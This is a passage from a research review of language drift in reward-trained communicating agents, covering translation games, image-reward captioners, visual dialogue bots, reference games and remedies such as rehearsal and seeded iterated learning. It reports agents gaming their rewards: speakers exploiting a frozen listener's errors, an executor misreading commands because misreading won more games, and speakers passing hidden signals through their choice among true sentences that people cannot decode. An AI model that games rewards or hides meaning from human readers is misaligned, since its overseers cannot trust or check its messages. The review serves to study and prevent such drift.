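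Better text helped more than pictures did, which is a more serious problem for the claim. Replacing the Wikipedia model with one trained on COCO captions raised English BLEU by 3.4 points without any image reward, more than adding images to the Wikipedia model did. Lee and colleagues argued that images were still useful alongside "a much stronger LM" trained on all three collections. But that model preserved English less well than either caption model did, so either caption model would have been a harder test.

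Some of the gain may also have come from the captions used to train the ranker. It was trained on Flickr30k, the source of Multi30k's photographs, so its training data probably included human English captions for many of the same pictures. This cannot explain the whole gain, because images still helped when the language model was trained on Flickr30k captions too.

Other methods preserved meaning without training on images. Lu and colleagues repeated supervised training on human translations during the game, which kept English BLEU at 29.7. They used images only to measure drift, by testing how often a ranker could use the English message to pick the right photograph out of 20. The ranker succeeded 21.9% of the time before the game, 9.7% after unanchored training without the length limit, and 23.7% with the repeated supervised training. Seeded iterated learning, in which a model repeatedly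 imitates a copy of itself that has briefly trained for the reward, kept the ranker's success rate at 21.7%.

### Smaller losses when others ran the game

The size of the drift depended heavily on how researchers ran the game. In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) returned to REINFORCE and tried both small recurrent networks, like those of 2019, and transformers, the architecture of current language models. The table compares unanchored training in each version of the game. The groups computed BLEU differently, so only changes within a row are informative.

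| Version | English BLEU before | English BLEU after | German BLEU before | German BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 27.2 | 12.4 | 16.3 | 24.5 |
| Lu and colleagues, no length limit | 29.4 | 14.5 | 15.7 | 27.1 |
| Lu and colleagues, length limit | 29.4 | 23.4 | 15.7 | 26.9 |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues, recurrent | 32.6 | 30.0 | 18.0 | 30.3 |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues, transformer | 36.2 | 29.6 | 23.8 | 33.2 |

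With recurrent networks, Noukhovitch and colleagues lost only 2.6 points of English BLEU and improved the German more than Lee and colleagues had. They suspect that training in the earlier studies continued after the German had stopped improving, so the English deteriorated for no benefit. In their transformer runs, English BLEU first rose, probably because A was adapting from talks to captions, and fell only later, so longer runs show more drift.

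Training for too long can only be part of the explanation, because Lee and colleagues say they stopped each run based on its German score on development data. Noukhovitch and colleagues also calculated the baseline differently and prepared the text in a different order, but did not test these changes separately.

Their results also weaken one argument about why the language drifts. In the 2019 experiment, the fluency reward improved the German by 2.4 to 3.2 points, which suggested that the drifted English was a worse code than ordinary English. In the 2023 recurrent version, the fluency reward reduced the drop in the English score from 2.6 points to 1.1 but left the German score almost unchanged, at 30.2 compared with 30.3. The drift there seems mostly to have neither helped nor hurt the agents. None of these comparisons suggests that the agents had found a better code than English.

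### Sentences that no photograph can check

Image captions suit this remedy unusually well. Lee and colleagues illustrated the need for it with an intended message about two elephants and a lion. An agent rewarded for fluency might send "democracy is a political system" instead, and a photograph of the animals would reveal the mistake. But if the intended message had been about democracy, no photograph could have confirmed it.

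In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), Lu, Singhal and colleagues draw the same contrast between the game's two datasets. The talks used for initial training are generic text, whereas Multi30k contains only picture captions. Most of what matters in a negotiation, including offers, conditions and refusals, is invisible.

The word counts from the TED talks offer some evidence that the benefit extends further. No photographs accompany the talks, yet the agent trained with the image reward kept more of their nouns, verbs and adjectives. Having to use "child" correctly in captions may help a network keep using it correctly elsewhere. It is unclear from the counts whether this holds for words that never appear in captions.

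*Learning to translate by learning to communicate* (Downey, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a picture game could improve translation of ordinary text. The researchers started from mBART, a large model trained on 25 languages, and had no human translations to train on. In one version of the game, the model described a picture in one of two languages, and a receiver tried to pick the picture out of a set. In another, the model received an English caption and wrote a message in either language, which the receiver used to pick the picture. Both versions included a KL penalty to limit drift. Afterwards, the model trained on its own back-translations.

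The version that used only pictures did not help overall. Compared with back-translation alone, average BLEU rose by 3% for Chinese but fell by 2% for German, by 5% for Nepali, and from 2.95 to 0.04 for Sinhala. The version with captions raised BLEU for all four languages, by between 0.1% for German and 15% for Nepali. These scores are from the best of three runs, and Downey and colleagues report large variation between runs. Unlike the baseline, the models trained with the game were also trained on English captions, so the gains may not come from the game itself.

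### Image rewards in later captioning systems

Including pictures in a task does not by itself prevent drift. Two years before the translation game, Zhu, Zhang and Metaxas (2017), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking*, trained agents to identify an object in an image by talking about it. The agents' language drifted, and although a modified reward made the dialogues easier to interpret, drift remained the method's main problem. The captioner that wrote "it is camping camping" was also playing a game with pictures. In the translation game, by contrast, the ranker learned from human captions beforehand, and the game's training objective updated only the two agents, so A could not teach the ranker that "punk" means "child".

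A ranker that does not adapt can still reward bad grammar. The clearest evidence comes from captioners trained with CLIP, a much larger model that learned to match images with text from the web. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) trained a captioner only to raise its CLIP score. A retrieval model picked the right image first for 42.5% of its captions, compared with 29.5% for human captions and 21.8% for a supervised captioner's. However, BLEU fell from 32.5 to 6.2. Some of that drop reflects correct details that the references omit, but repetition and stray words also damaged the captions. One caption of an airport ended "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn".

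The remedy resembled the one from 2019. The researchers made ungrammatical captions by repeating, removing and shuffling words in human captions, and trained part of the reward model to distinguish them from the originals. Adding this grammar score raised BLEU to 16.9, while the retrieval rate fell only to 35.8%. On 50 images, people preferred the resulting captions in 49.0% of comparisons and the supervised model's captions in 41.8%.

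*Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training* (2024) measured the grammatical damage. After a captioner was trained on the CLIP score alone, 99.2% of its captions ended with a word such as a preposition or determiner, up from 0.3% before. When a different image encoder supplied the captioner's input, the share was 34.8%. In the first system, the average number of repeated words per caption also rose from 1.5 to 12.2. The paper attributes the damage to CLIP matching an image with a bag of words and largely ignoring their order. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) also found repetition and broken grammar after training on CLIP-based rewards.

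Image rewards are not inherently at fault. The 2024 study of bad endings also fine-tuned CLIP with additional machine-made captions and images and used the fine-tuned model as the reward. This reduced bad endings from 99.2% to 0.7%, though captions still contained 5.1 repeated words on average. A reward that combined the original CLIP score with similarity to human captions reduced bad endings to 0.3% and repeated words to 2.6.

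These captioners show the same pattern as the translation game on a larger scale. An image reward keeps the content tied to the picture, but something else has to protect the grammar. They do not show whether grounding would help a system that talks about things a camera can't record. As of 2023, according to Noukhovitch and colleagues, nobody had used grounding in another medium for RLHF or at scale.

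## Whether people still understood the agents

In the translation game, the German network correctly read "punk" as "child", although no English speaker would. Agents that train together keep adjusting to each other (co-adaptation), so they can settle on readings that nobody else shares. The reward doesn't measure this, because it depends only on whether the partner responded correctly. The direct test is to replace the partner with a person.

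### Bots that discuss a hidden picture

Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two bots to talk about a photograph. The answer bot sees the picture. The question bot sees only a one-sentence caption and asks ten questions. After each answer, the question bot predicts a vector, a list of numbers that represents the picture's content. Both bots then receive the same reward:

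r = distance from the true vector before the exchange − distance after it

An exchange earns a positive reward if it improves the prediction and a negative one if it makes the prediction worse.

Both bots started as supervised models, trained on conversations between pairs of people about photographs. The researchers then introduced the reward gradually, much as MIXER had done. At first it applied only to the last of the ten rounds, and the bots kept imitating people in the other nine. With each pass through the data, the reward began one round earlier.

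After reward training, the question bot's final prediction ranked the correct picture more than 3 percentile points higher among about 9,500 test images. The answers also became more specific. The supervised answer bot often replied "I can't tell", which gave its partner no information, whereas the reward-trained bot might add a guess that the object was black.

Das and colleagues also showed these dialogues to people and asked them to guess which of 16 pictures the bots were discussing. People needed an average of 2.73 guesses to find the correct picture after a reward-trained dialogue, compared with 3.70 after a supervised one. A shared reward therefore does not always produce a private code, at least when training starts from human dialogue and introduces the reward slowly.

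Without human dialogue, nothing in training favored a code that people could follow. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, gave similar bots symbols with no initial meaning. The answer bot saw one of 64 objects, each with a shape, a color and a style. The question bot had two rounds to find out two of these attributes. The bots trained on 80% of the objects and learned to identify both attributes every time. The researchers then tested them on the rest, which combined familiar attributes in new ways.

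| Restrictions on the bots | Both attributes correct on new objects | Code the bots developed |
|---|---|---|
| 64 symbols each | 25.6% | A separate pair of symbols for each object |
| 3 question symbols, 12 answer symbols | 38.5% | Answers whose meaning depends on the round |
| 3 question symbols, 4 answer symbols, no memory for the answer bot | 74.4% | A stable symbol for each attribute and value |

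With 64 symbols, the answer bot mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object, such as 14 and 31 for a filled red triangle. The middle setting had exactly enough symbols for a simple code, with one question for each attribute and one answer for each of the 12 values, but the bots developed a different code. The question bot used its first symbol to indicate which two attributes it needed, and the two answers had meaning only as a pair.

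Only the tightest restrictions gave the symbols consistent meanings. All three codes earned full reward on the training objects, so the reward did not favor the one a person could learn most easily.

### Replacing the question bot with a person

The people in Das and colleagues' study only read finished conversations. Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, had people question the answer bots directly. A player asked nine questions about a hidden picture and then guessed from a pool of similar pictures until they found it. The researchers collected 560 games, half with the supervised answer bot and half with the reward-trained one. They also ran the game with question bots as players. The table gives the average number of guesses, so lower is better.

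| Questioner | Supervised answer bot | Reward-trained answer bot |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.86 | 7.19 |
| Supervised question bot | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Reward-trained question bot | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The bots needed fewer guesses after reward training. People did slightly worse with the reward-trained answer bot, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). Players gave the two bots similar ratings for fluency, accuracy and four other qualities. Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded that better results between bots did not predict better results with people.

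Their table suggests a more specific reason: people asked the questions in this experiment, and most of the improvement was in the questions. Replacing the supervised question bot with the reward-trained one saved 0.6 to 0.9 guesses, while replacing the answer bot saved at most 0.3. That would also explain why people benefited in the earlier study, where they read the trained bot's questions. Neither experiment shows that the answer bot had developed a private code.

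### One speaker, one listener and two pictures

Lazaridou and colleagues found much clearer evidence that agents could understand each other when people could not understand them. Their picture game used about 10,000 cartoon scenes, each with several captions written by people. Many of the scenes showed two children called Mike and Jenny. The speaker described one of two pictures, the target, and both agents received a reward of 1 if the listener picked it and −1 if not.

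Winning this game takes more than good English. On difficult pairs, where the pictures are similar, people chose correctly 81% of the time when given a random human caption of the target, and 97% of the time when a human speaker had seen both pictures and picked the most useful caption. The reward was meant to teach a captioner the same skill of mentioning whatever distinguishes the target.

In the main experiment, the listener learned at the same time as the speaker. The researchers then replaced it with people and collected 400 judgments for each speaker. They compared several ways of combining the reward with English:

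- One speaker learned a code from scratch.
- Others started as captioners, and the reward changed the captioner itself. Some of these also had a KL penalty or went on imitating human captions.
- The rest left the captioner frozen and used the reward only to choose among its sentences.

They called this last method reranking. The frozen captioner writes 20 candidate sentences about the target, and a second network, which sees both pictures, selects one. The reward trains only the second network. In the version they call the noisy channel, each sentence s gets the score

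score(s) = p(target | s, both pictures) × p(s | target)

The first factor is the estimated probability that a listener will pick the target after reading the sentence. The second is the captioner's own probability for the sentence. Suppose "Jenny is standing" has a captioner probability of 0.10 but fits both pictures, so a listener would be right half the time and the score is 0.05. If "Jenny is wearing a hat" has a captioner probability of only 0.06 but would lead a listener to the target 95% of the time, it scores higher, at 0.057.

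A simpler reranker scores each sentence directly from the two pictures, without separately estimating what a listener would do. The table shows how often the trained listener and people chose correctly on difficult pairs.

| Speaker | Trained listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| Code learned from scratch | 98% | 50% |
| Captioner trained on reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captioner trained on reward with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
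| Captioner trained on reward and some imitation | 94% | 71% |
| Untouched captioner | 77% | 78% |
| Direct reranker | 92% | 81% |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 83% | 86% |

The trained listener's accuracy predicted people's accuracy poorly, and not only for the code learned from scratch. Whenever the reward changed the captioner itself, the trained listener did better than with the untouched captioner, but people did worse.

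With continued imitation, people reached only 71% accuracy, although the trained listener's 94% looked like a complete repair. Reward training had lowered people's accuracy by 16 points, and the KL penalty recovered 7 of them. Only the noisy-channel reranker was significantly better for people than the untouched captioner. At 87%, it matched a simple program that chose the human caption sharing the fewest words with captions of the other picture.

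Rerankers depend on the frozen captioner to produce at least one useful candidate. When Lazaridou and colleagues replaced its sentences with human captions, people's accuracy rose to 93% with the direct reranker and 88% with the noisy channel. The researchers expected reranking to work poorly with a general language model such as GPT-2, whose samples might not fit the situation at all.

### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

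People can misunderstand a message because it is broken, because its words are wrong, or because the agents use it in a way people do not know. Lazaridou and colleagues distinguished three kinds of drift by these causes and proposed a measure for each.

Structural drift, the loss of grammar in captions such as "it is camping camping", was measured by the log-probability of a message under a language model that does not see the pictures. The average was −8.6 for the captioner before reinforcement learning, −442 after training on reward alone, and −11.8 after training with the KL penalty.

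In one case of **semantic drift**, a change in what words mean, a speaker described a tent on the ground with "the tent is in the tree". The researchers measured drift by the log-probability that a separate captioning model, shown the target picture, assigned to the message, and by how many of the message's content words appeared in human captions of the picture. Reward training alone cut the word overlap from 0.73 to 0.33. Both measures also fall when the grammar breaks down, so they do not isolate changes in meaning.

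The sentence about the tree came from the direct reranker, whose captioner never changed. Freezing the captioner does not guarantee true sentences, because it sometimes writes false ones and the reranker can learn to select them if the listener responds well.

**Pragmatic drift** occurs when a message is fluent and literally true but the trained listener interprets it differently from a person. Lazaridou and colleagues estimated it by subtracting people's accuracy from the trained listener's. The difference was 20 points for the captioner trained on reward alone. But that captioner's messages were also ungrammatical, which would confuse people even if the agents shared no private convention, so the difference doesn't isolate pragmatic drift from the other two kinds.

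### True sentences with a private meaning

To isolate pragmatic drift, the researchers restricted the speaker to captions people had written about the target, so every available message was grammatical and true. The direct reranker chose among these captions, and the researchers varied how much else the reward could change.

| Parts that the reward could change | Trained listener | People |
|---|---|---|
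| Reranker | 88% | 92% |
| Reranker and speaker's image network | 92% | 90% |
| Reranker and both agents' image networks | 96% | 88% |

As more parts of the two agents became trainable, the agents understood each other better, while people understood them slightly less. In one test, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess which picture it meant, but the trained listener picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the agents might have used the sentence to mean that Mike's hat was yellow, or that the target was the darker picture, but did not establish which convention the agents had learned.

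A speaker can send a hidden signal through its choice among true sentences. In an invented example, every picture has one caption about Mike and one about Jenny. The speaker could choose the Mike caption whenever the target is the darker picture and the Jenny caption whenever it is the lighter one. Once the listener learned that "Mike" means the darker picture, it would always choose correctly, even when the caption described both pictures equally well.

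In such a code, the signal is the speaker's choice of sentence, so finding it requires a reader who did not take part in the training. Fluency checks cannot detect it because a person wrote every sentence, and checking each sentence against the target picture does not help because all of them are true.

The effect in this experiment was small. If each figure rests on 400 judgments, as in the main experiment, the fall in people's accuracy from 92% to 88% is just under two standard errors and could be chance. The trained listener's change from 4 points below people to 8 points above them is harder to dismiss. Its improvement clearly did not come from messages that were more informative to everyone. People also still did better with these captions than with the untouched captioner's sentences, so the private convention did little harm to their understanding.

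### Training with a frozen listener

A frozen listener cannot learn a new convention, so Lazaridou and colleagues trained another listener on distinctive human captions and then froze it. When they used it only for testing, its accuracy predicted people's accuracy quite well. The two were within 2 points of each other for five of the seven reward-trained speakers that used machine-written English. The largest gap was 8 points, for the captioner with the KL penalty.

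They then used the frozen listener to supply the reward. The table compares people's accuracy after each kind of training.

| Speaker | People, after training with a learning listener | People, after training with the frozen listener | Frozen listener, after training with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner with a KL penalty | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Captioner with some imitation | 71% | 68% | 80% |
| Direct reranker | 81% | 86% | 93% |
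| Noisy-channel reranker | 86% | 87% | 88% |

Freezing the listener helped people understand two of the four speakers and made little difference for the other two. People still did slightly worse with the KL-penalized captioner than with the untouched one, at 75% compared with 78%.

The frozen listener also became a less reliable test once speakers trained on its judgments. For the captioner with some imitation, the listener and people had both scored 71% before the listener supplied the reward. Afterward, the listener scored 80% and people scored 68%. The speaker had presumably learned to exploit the listener's mistakes, as the reward-trained negotiation agents did with their frozen partner. A developer who trains a speaker against a frozen listener would need a different listener, or people, to evaluate it.

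### Training with several partners

Another approach lets the partners learn but makes it harder for them to establish a private code. In *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018) compared drifting bots to twins who develop their own language. They argued that people keep to a common language because they have to talk to a whole community.

They built their own bots for the picture-guessing dialogue and trained them with one bot of each kind, one question bot and three answer bots, or three question bots and one answer bot. When there were three bots of one kind, the program randomly chose which of them would take part for each batch of pictures. All copies started from the same supervised model, so at first English was the only code they shared. An odd use of a word that succeeds with one partner is likely to fail with another that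 has not yet adapted to it.

The single pair drifted despite the gradual schedule that Das and colleagues had used. This training can produce incoherent exchanges, and the paper gives the example of the question "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?" and the answer "you couldn't be late teens, his". The researchers asked 61 people to rank the dialogues from four systems from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) on a total of 102 pictures.

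| Quality | Supervised | Single pair | Three answer bots | Three question bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of questions | 1.97 | 3.57 | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| Grammar of questions | 2.16 | 3.67 | 2.24 | 1.91 |
| Relevance of answers | 2.09 | 3.77 | 2.28 | 1.84 |
| Grammar of answers | 2.20 | 3.75 | 2.05 | 1.98 |

Having three partners restored the language to about the supervised level, with little loss in task performance. The supervised bots became worse at identifying the picture as the conversation went on, while performance held steady in all three reward-trained arrangements.

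Part of the benefit may have come from training each bot less. The three arrangements trained for the same total time, so when a bot had three copies, each took part in only about a third of the batches. This cannot directly explain the results for the lone question bot, which took part in every batch and whose grammar still ranked 2.24, compared with 3.67 in the single pair. But its partners changed more slowly, which could have helped even if they had all been identical. Training with a single partner at a lower learning rate would have helped test this.

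The rankings are also hard to reconcile with Das and colleagues' finding that reward-trained dialogues helped people. The two studies measured different things, and an ungrammatical dialogue can still contain useful clues. The bots probably differed too, because players in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' study had noticed no loss of fluency in the earlier answer bot.

Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether people could identify the pictures from the dialogues. The bots' answers could have been fluent and relevant but still relied on conventions that only the bots shared. The reward also does not prevent a group of four from drifting together, although this should take longer than with two.

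### Training on several tasks

In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) kept a single receiver of messages but used it for several tasks. They first analyzed a game small enough to solve exactly. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". An executor reads the message and pushes a button. The correct button is red for the triangle and blue for the square.

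Let θ_I be the probability that the instructor names the correct button, and θ_E the probability that the executor pushes the button it reads about. The pair succeeds if both of these happen or if neither does:

P(success) = θ_I θ_E + (1 − θ_I)(1 − θ_E)

The second term allows the meanings to reverse. If the instructor always names the wrong button and the executor always pushes the button that wasn't named, the pair earns full reward. The slope of the success rate with respect to θ_E is 2θ_I − 1, so training makes the executor more faithful to English only while the instructor is right more than half the time. Likewise, training makes the instructor more accurate only while θ_E is above one half.

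Jacob and colleagues proved that, with very small gradient steps, the meanings reverse whenever θ_I + θ_E starts below 1. For example, if the instructor at first names the correct button 20% of the time and the executor follows English 70% of the time, the sum is 0.9, and the executor eventually learns to do the opposite of what the message says.

They then added a task in which the triangle calls for blue and the square for red, with its own instructor but the same executor. Both instructors start with the same habits, so if one is right 20% of the time on the original task, the other is right 80% of the time on the new one. Their effects on the executor cancel out at first. An executor that follows English more than half the time teaches each instructor the correct message for its task. Both instructors then push the executor further toward English, and the meanings never reverse.

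The proof applies to agents with one adjustable number each and to instructors that start out identical. The danger it describes is also fairly unusual, because if the instructor's and executor's numbers both start above one half, they add up to more than 1 and the meanings are safe even with a single task. Agents with good supervised training would normally start that high, so their drift must have other causes.

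The researchers found one such cause in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which one agent, the instructor, sends commands to another, the executor, which controls an army. Both agents first learned from 5,392 games played by pairs of people, then trained together on a reward for winning. The instructor could send only the 500 most common human commands, so grammar could not deteriorate. But the executor's reading of "swordman" shifted toward spearmen. Spearmen were slightly stronger overall, so an executor that misread the command won more often.

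They trained the multitask executor on three sets of rules that gave the units different strengths, with a separate instructor for each set. To test both executors, they sampled commands to build a particular unit and added up the probability of building the wrong one across all unit types. The total was 1.98 for the multitask executor and 2.98 for the single-task one.

Each executor also played with an unfamiliar instructor that only imitated people. The multitask executor won 60.7% of its games and the single-task executor won 48.4%. In three further pairings, with instructors trained under other rules, the multitask executor led by 13 to 15 percentage points.

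Much of that lead probably came from extra practice. The multitask executor had played as many games under each of the three sets of rules as the single-task executor had played under one, so it had three times as much practice in total. When the single-task executor got the same amount of practice, it won 59.2% of games with the instructor that imitated people. Across all four pairings, the multitask executor's lead shrank to between 1.5 and 4.2 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues did not test either executor with human instructors.

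### Conventions that people can follow

People also develop private conventions, which are useful when both sides have seen them form. A host who has once directed a visitor to the eighth-floor patio of the computer science building can say "the patio" the next time. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a large model to shorten its messages in this way.

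The speaker was Gemma-3-12B, a Google model that reads text and images. In each simulated game, it described four pictures five times each to a separate listener model, and both models could see the earlier turns. On every turn, the speaker wrote four descriptions, and the listener guessed the picture from each. The speaker then learned to prefer the shortest description that had led to a correct guess over any that was longer or had led to a wrong guess. This method is a close substitute for reinforcement learning. The listener had learned from human captions and stayed fixed while the speaker trained.

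The researchers then replaced the listener with people. Over the course of a game with photographs, the trained speaker's messages became 41% shorter and people's success rose by 16%. With tangrams, which are abstract shapes with no standard names, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the last round, people also responded faster to this speaker than to one trained only for success.

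The objective had to reward both success and brevity. A speaker trained only for success was more accurate overall, but during a game its messages grew 7% longer and its accuracy did not improve. With a speaker trained only for brevity, the accuracy of a GPT-5-mini listener fell almost to chance.

The comparison with Lazaridou and colleagues' experiment is limited because the fixed listener could not develop a convention with the speaker during training. The human players also saw each convention develop from a fuller description. In one game, the speaker stopped mentioning kites because they did not distinguish the pictures, and its partner could tell from earlier turns what the shorter message referred to.

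As the messages became shorter, the speaker dropped articles and prepositions more often than nouns, verbs and adjectives, as people do in the same game. A language model trained on ordinary prose would probably score the later messages as less fluent, even though people understood them better. By contrast, "Mike has a hat" was fluent but gave people no useful information.

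## Repeating supervised training during reward training

Rehearsal keeps training the model on supervised examples while it learns from the reward, so the model continues to receive human text. Adding partners or tasks makes a private code harder to establish but doesn't supply more human text. The summarizers trained on both ROUGE and imitation used a form of rehearsal, as did the negotiation agents, which received one supervised update for every four reward updates.

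Developers can combine the two kinds of training in a weighted sum of losses:

L = L_task + α L_human

L_task falls as the agents do better at the task, and L_human is the cross-entropy loss on human text. A larger α makes the model match that text more closely. Developers can also alternate between blocks of reward and supervised updates, and the number and size of the updates then set the balance instead of α.

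### Why imitation should come first

In *Seeded self-play for language learning* (2019), Gupta, Lowe and colleagues wanted agents to learn a language from as few human examples as possible, and used a simple artificial language as a stand-in for a human one. A speaker and a listener first imitated a small set of correct messages, then alternated between self-play and further imitation so that they would not forget those messages. After practicing with many such pairs, a new listener needed about 20 examples to learn the language, compared with 150 for a listener that started from scratch.

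A year later, in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), the same group renamed the method supervised self-play and compared ways of scheduling it. They reasoned that the language they wanted had to agree with the human examples and work well in the game, so self-play could help in situations the examples didn't cover.

Some researchers had hoped to let agents invent a language first and translate it into a human one later. Lowe and colleagues tested this order in two games. In one, a speaker described an object with six properties, and a listener had to reconstruct it. In the other, a speaker described a photograph in English, and a listener picked it from a set of ten. The agents did best in both games when they trained on all the human examples before any self-play.

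A simpler game with one property, ten values and ten words shows why. Suppose the human examples cover four of the words. If the agents learn those four first, self-play pushes them to give each remaining value its own word, because using one word for two values lowers the reward. If they invent a code first, later supervised training corrects only those four words. One of the other six may already stand for the same value as a corrected word, so two words now name one value and the code no longer works.

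Inventing a language first has other drawbacks. Agents that start from nothing often fail to find any useful code, and the codes they do find tend to be unlike human language. Lowe and colleagues found that even when the invented languages had exactly the same structure as the target language, agents needed three times as many examples to learn the target as when supervision came first.

In the photograph game, agents that switched once from imitation to self-play did much worse than agents that alternated between the two. The alternating agents' score on human language usually fell after each block of self-play and recovered in the next supervised block. Over many rounds, both this score and the self-play score improved.

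The exact schedule mattered less. Freezing the speaker during some of the training helped slightly, but Lowe and colleagues found only small differences among the alternating schedules and doubted that the ranking would hold in other tasks. The results in *Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition* (2020) were broadly consistent with this, as its agents did well without any special schedule.

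These experiments provide little evidence about how well an agent writes, because Lowe and colleagues set out to train a listener and judged it by how well it understood messages in the target language.

### Languages that pass through many learners

Rehearsal needs suitable human text. Lu and colleagues wanted a method that didn't, and took one from research on how languages evolve. In *Spontaneous evolution of linguistic structure*, Kirby (2001) simulated a chain of learners, each of which learned its language from the output of an earlier one. The language changed substantially even though nothing in the simulation favored agents that communicated well.

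This process is called iterated learning. Much of its effect comes from a learning bottleneck, which means that each learner sees only a small part of the language and has to infer the rest. A learner can infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to new cases, but a rare exception disappears from the language if it isn't among the examples.

*Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014) describes an experiment that shows this in people. Participants learned made-up names for pictures of moving colored shapes, and the names they then produced were taught to the next participant. Each person saw names for only some of the pictures but had to name all of them. One chain began with random names, but by the tenth participant "ne" meant black, "ho" meant circle and "plo" meant bouncing, so a black bouncing circle was a "nehoplo".

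The habits a model picks up in reward training, such as stray words and erratic repetition, are often irregular. A second model trained only briefly to imitate one that has drifted in this way should therefore learn its consistent improvements and miss many of its oddities.

But iterated learning could also destroy the language it is supposed to protect. In a mathematical model that Kirby and colleagues review, the chain ends up with whatever languages are easiest for the learners, regardless of where it started. English is full of irregularities, so a chain of untrained networks might replace it with something simpler. Lu and colleagues therefore start the chain from a model already trained on English and never return to an untrained network, a method they call seeded iterated learning.

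### One round of seeded iterated learning

In the French-to-English-to-German translation game, the current pair of networks is the student. A round goes as follows:

1. The program copies both student networks to make a teacher pair.
2. The teacher pair trains on the translation task for 4,000 updates, with nothing to protect its English.
3. The teacher's French-to-English network translates French captions, always choosing the most likely next word.
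4. The student's French-to-English network trains for 200 updates to imitate these translations.
5. The student's English-to-German network trains for 300 updates on the student's new English, which stays fixed during this step.
6. The program discards the teacher, and the next round begins with a copy of the updated student.

The student starts step 4 with the parameters it had before the teacher's reward training, and 200 updates should move it only part of the way toward the teacher. Kirby's learners faced a bottleneck because they saw few examples. Lu and colleagues limit the number of updates rather than the number of examples, because neural networks generalize poorly from very small samples.

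No human English enters the loop after the start, so the only source of English is the student's parameters, which carry over from one round to the next. Lu and colleagues also tried resetting the student to the original supervised model in every round, but the translation score soon stopped improving.

### A language of 25 words

Lu and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial language. Each object had five properties with five possible values each, giving 3,125 possible objects. The language had one word for each of the 25 values, so a correct description was five words long. A sender described an object, and a receiver had to recover its properties.

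The networks learned correct descriptions of only 10 objects, because with more they learned the whole language and it did not drift. They then played the game with 30 objects and were tested on the remaining 3,085. Before the game, about 65% of the sender's words were correct, and the receiver recovered about 65% of the properties.

Reward training alone improved both scores, but the receiver's ended up higher than the sender's, so the receiver must have recovered some properties from wrong words. This is a small case of semantic drift. Rehearsal had the same gap, and its language score became unstable late in training, perhaps because the model overfitted the 10 supervised objects. Seeded iterated learning did clearly better on both scores.

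Agents trained with each of the three methods reached 100% on their training objects, so their test scores differed only in how well they extended the language to new objects. A bottleneck should help with this, because a sender that always uses the same word for "red" is easier to imitate from a few examples than one whose word for "red" depends on the shape.

Varying the length of each phase gave mixed support for this explanation. As expected, the teacher's reward training worked best at a moderate length, since a long phase produced a teacher that had already drifted. Very long imitation should also have lowered the language score, by giving the student time to copy the teacher's drifted language, but it did so only when the student learned from the teacher's full set of word probabilities instead of its single most likely message. Much of the filtering may therefore happen in step 3,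 when the teacher's less likely words drop out, rather than in the short imitation that follows.

### Results in the translation game

During reward training, the translation networks also kept training on the TED talks from their supervised training. Lu and colleagues tried three values of α and took each run's scores from the point where its German was best. The last column gives a separate language model's average loss on the English, where a lower loss means more predictable text.

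| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Loss on the English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 |
| French-to-English network frozen | 22.02 | 29.39 | 2.49 |
| Reward only | 27.11 | 14.50 | 5.33 |
| Rehearsal, α = 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 |
| Rehearsal, α = 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 |
| Rehearsal, α = 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 2.15 |

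Seeded iterated learning gained 12.6 points of German BLEU and kept the English score where it was. Reward training alone gained about 11.4 and lost 14.9 points of English. (Lu and colleagues' text gives these changes as 11.3 and 10.2, which does not match the English score in their own results table.)

The effect of rehearsal depended on α, the weight given to supervised training. A light weight let the English drift, while heavier weights protected it but left the German scores 0.9 and 3.6 points below those of seeded iterated learning. Lu and colleagues describe this as an inherent trade-off between language and task performance. But at α = 1, rehearsal kept the English intact and matched the German score of reward training alone. Up to that weight, protecting the English did not reduce the reward, as one would expect if the networks were forgetting English rather than finding a better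 code.

The low loss after seeded iterated learning may partly reflect a shift toward caption style rather than better English, because the language model had learned from photo captions. The image ranker's success rate hardly changed, so the messages had become more predictable but no more informative.

People's judgments were also less clear-cut than the BLEU scores. When they could see the French, they preferred both seeded iterated learning and rehearsal to the supervised model in 60% of comparisons. When they saw only the English, they preferred the supervised model in 59% of comparisons with seeded iterated learning and 69% of those with rehearsal. The game had apparently made the translations more accurate but slightly less natural. People tended to favor seeded iterated learning over rehearsal, but there were too few judgments to rule out chance.

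Neither rehearsal nor seeded iterated learning could supply words the networks had never learned properly. For a caption about a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, the supervised model produced "a man named after a rock man". After rehearsal it produced "a man's being a kind of a kind of a kind", and after seeded iterated learning "a man that the datawall of the datad".

### Drift without policy gradients

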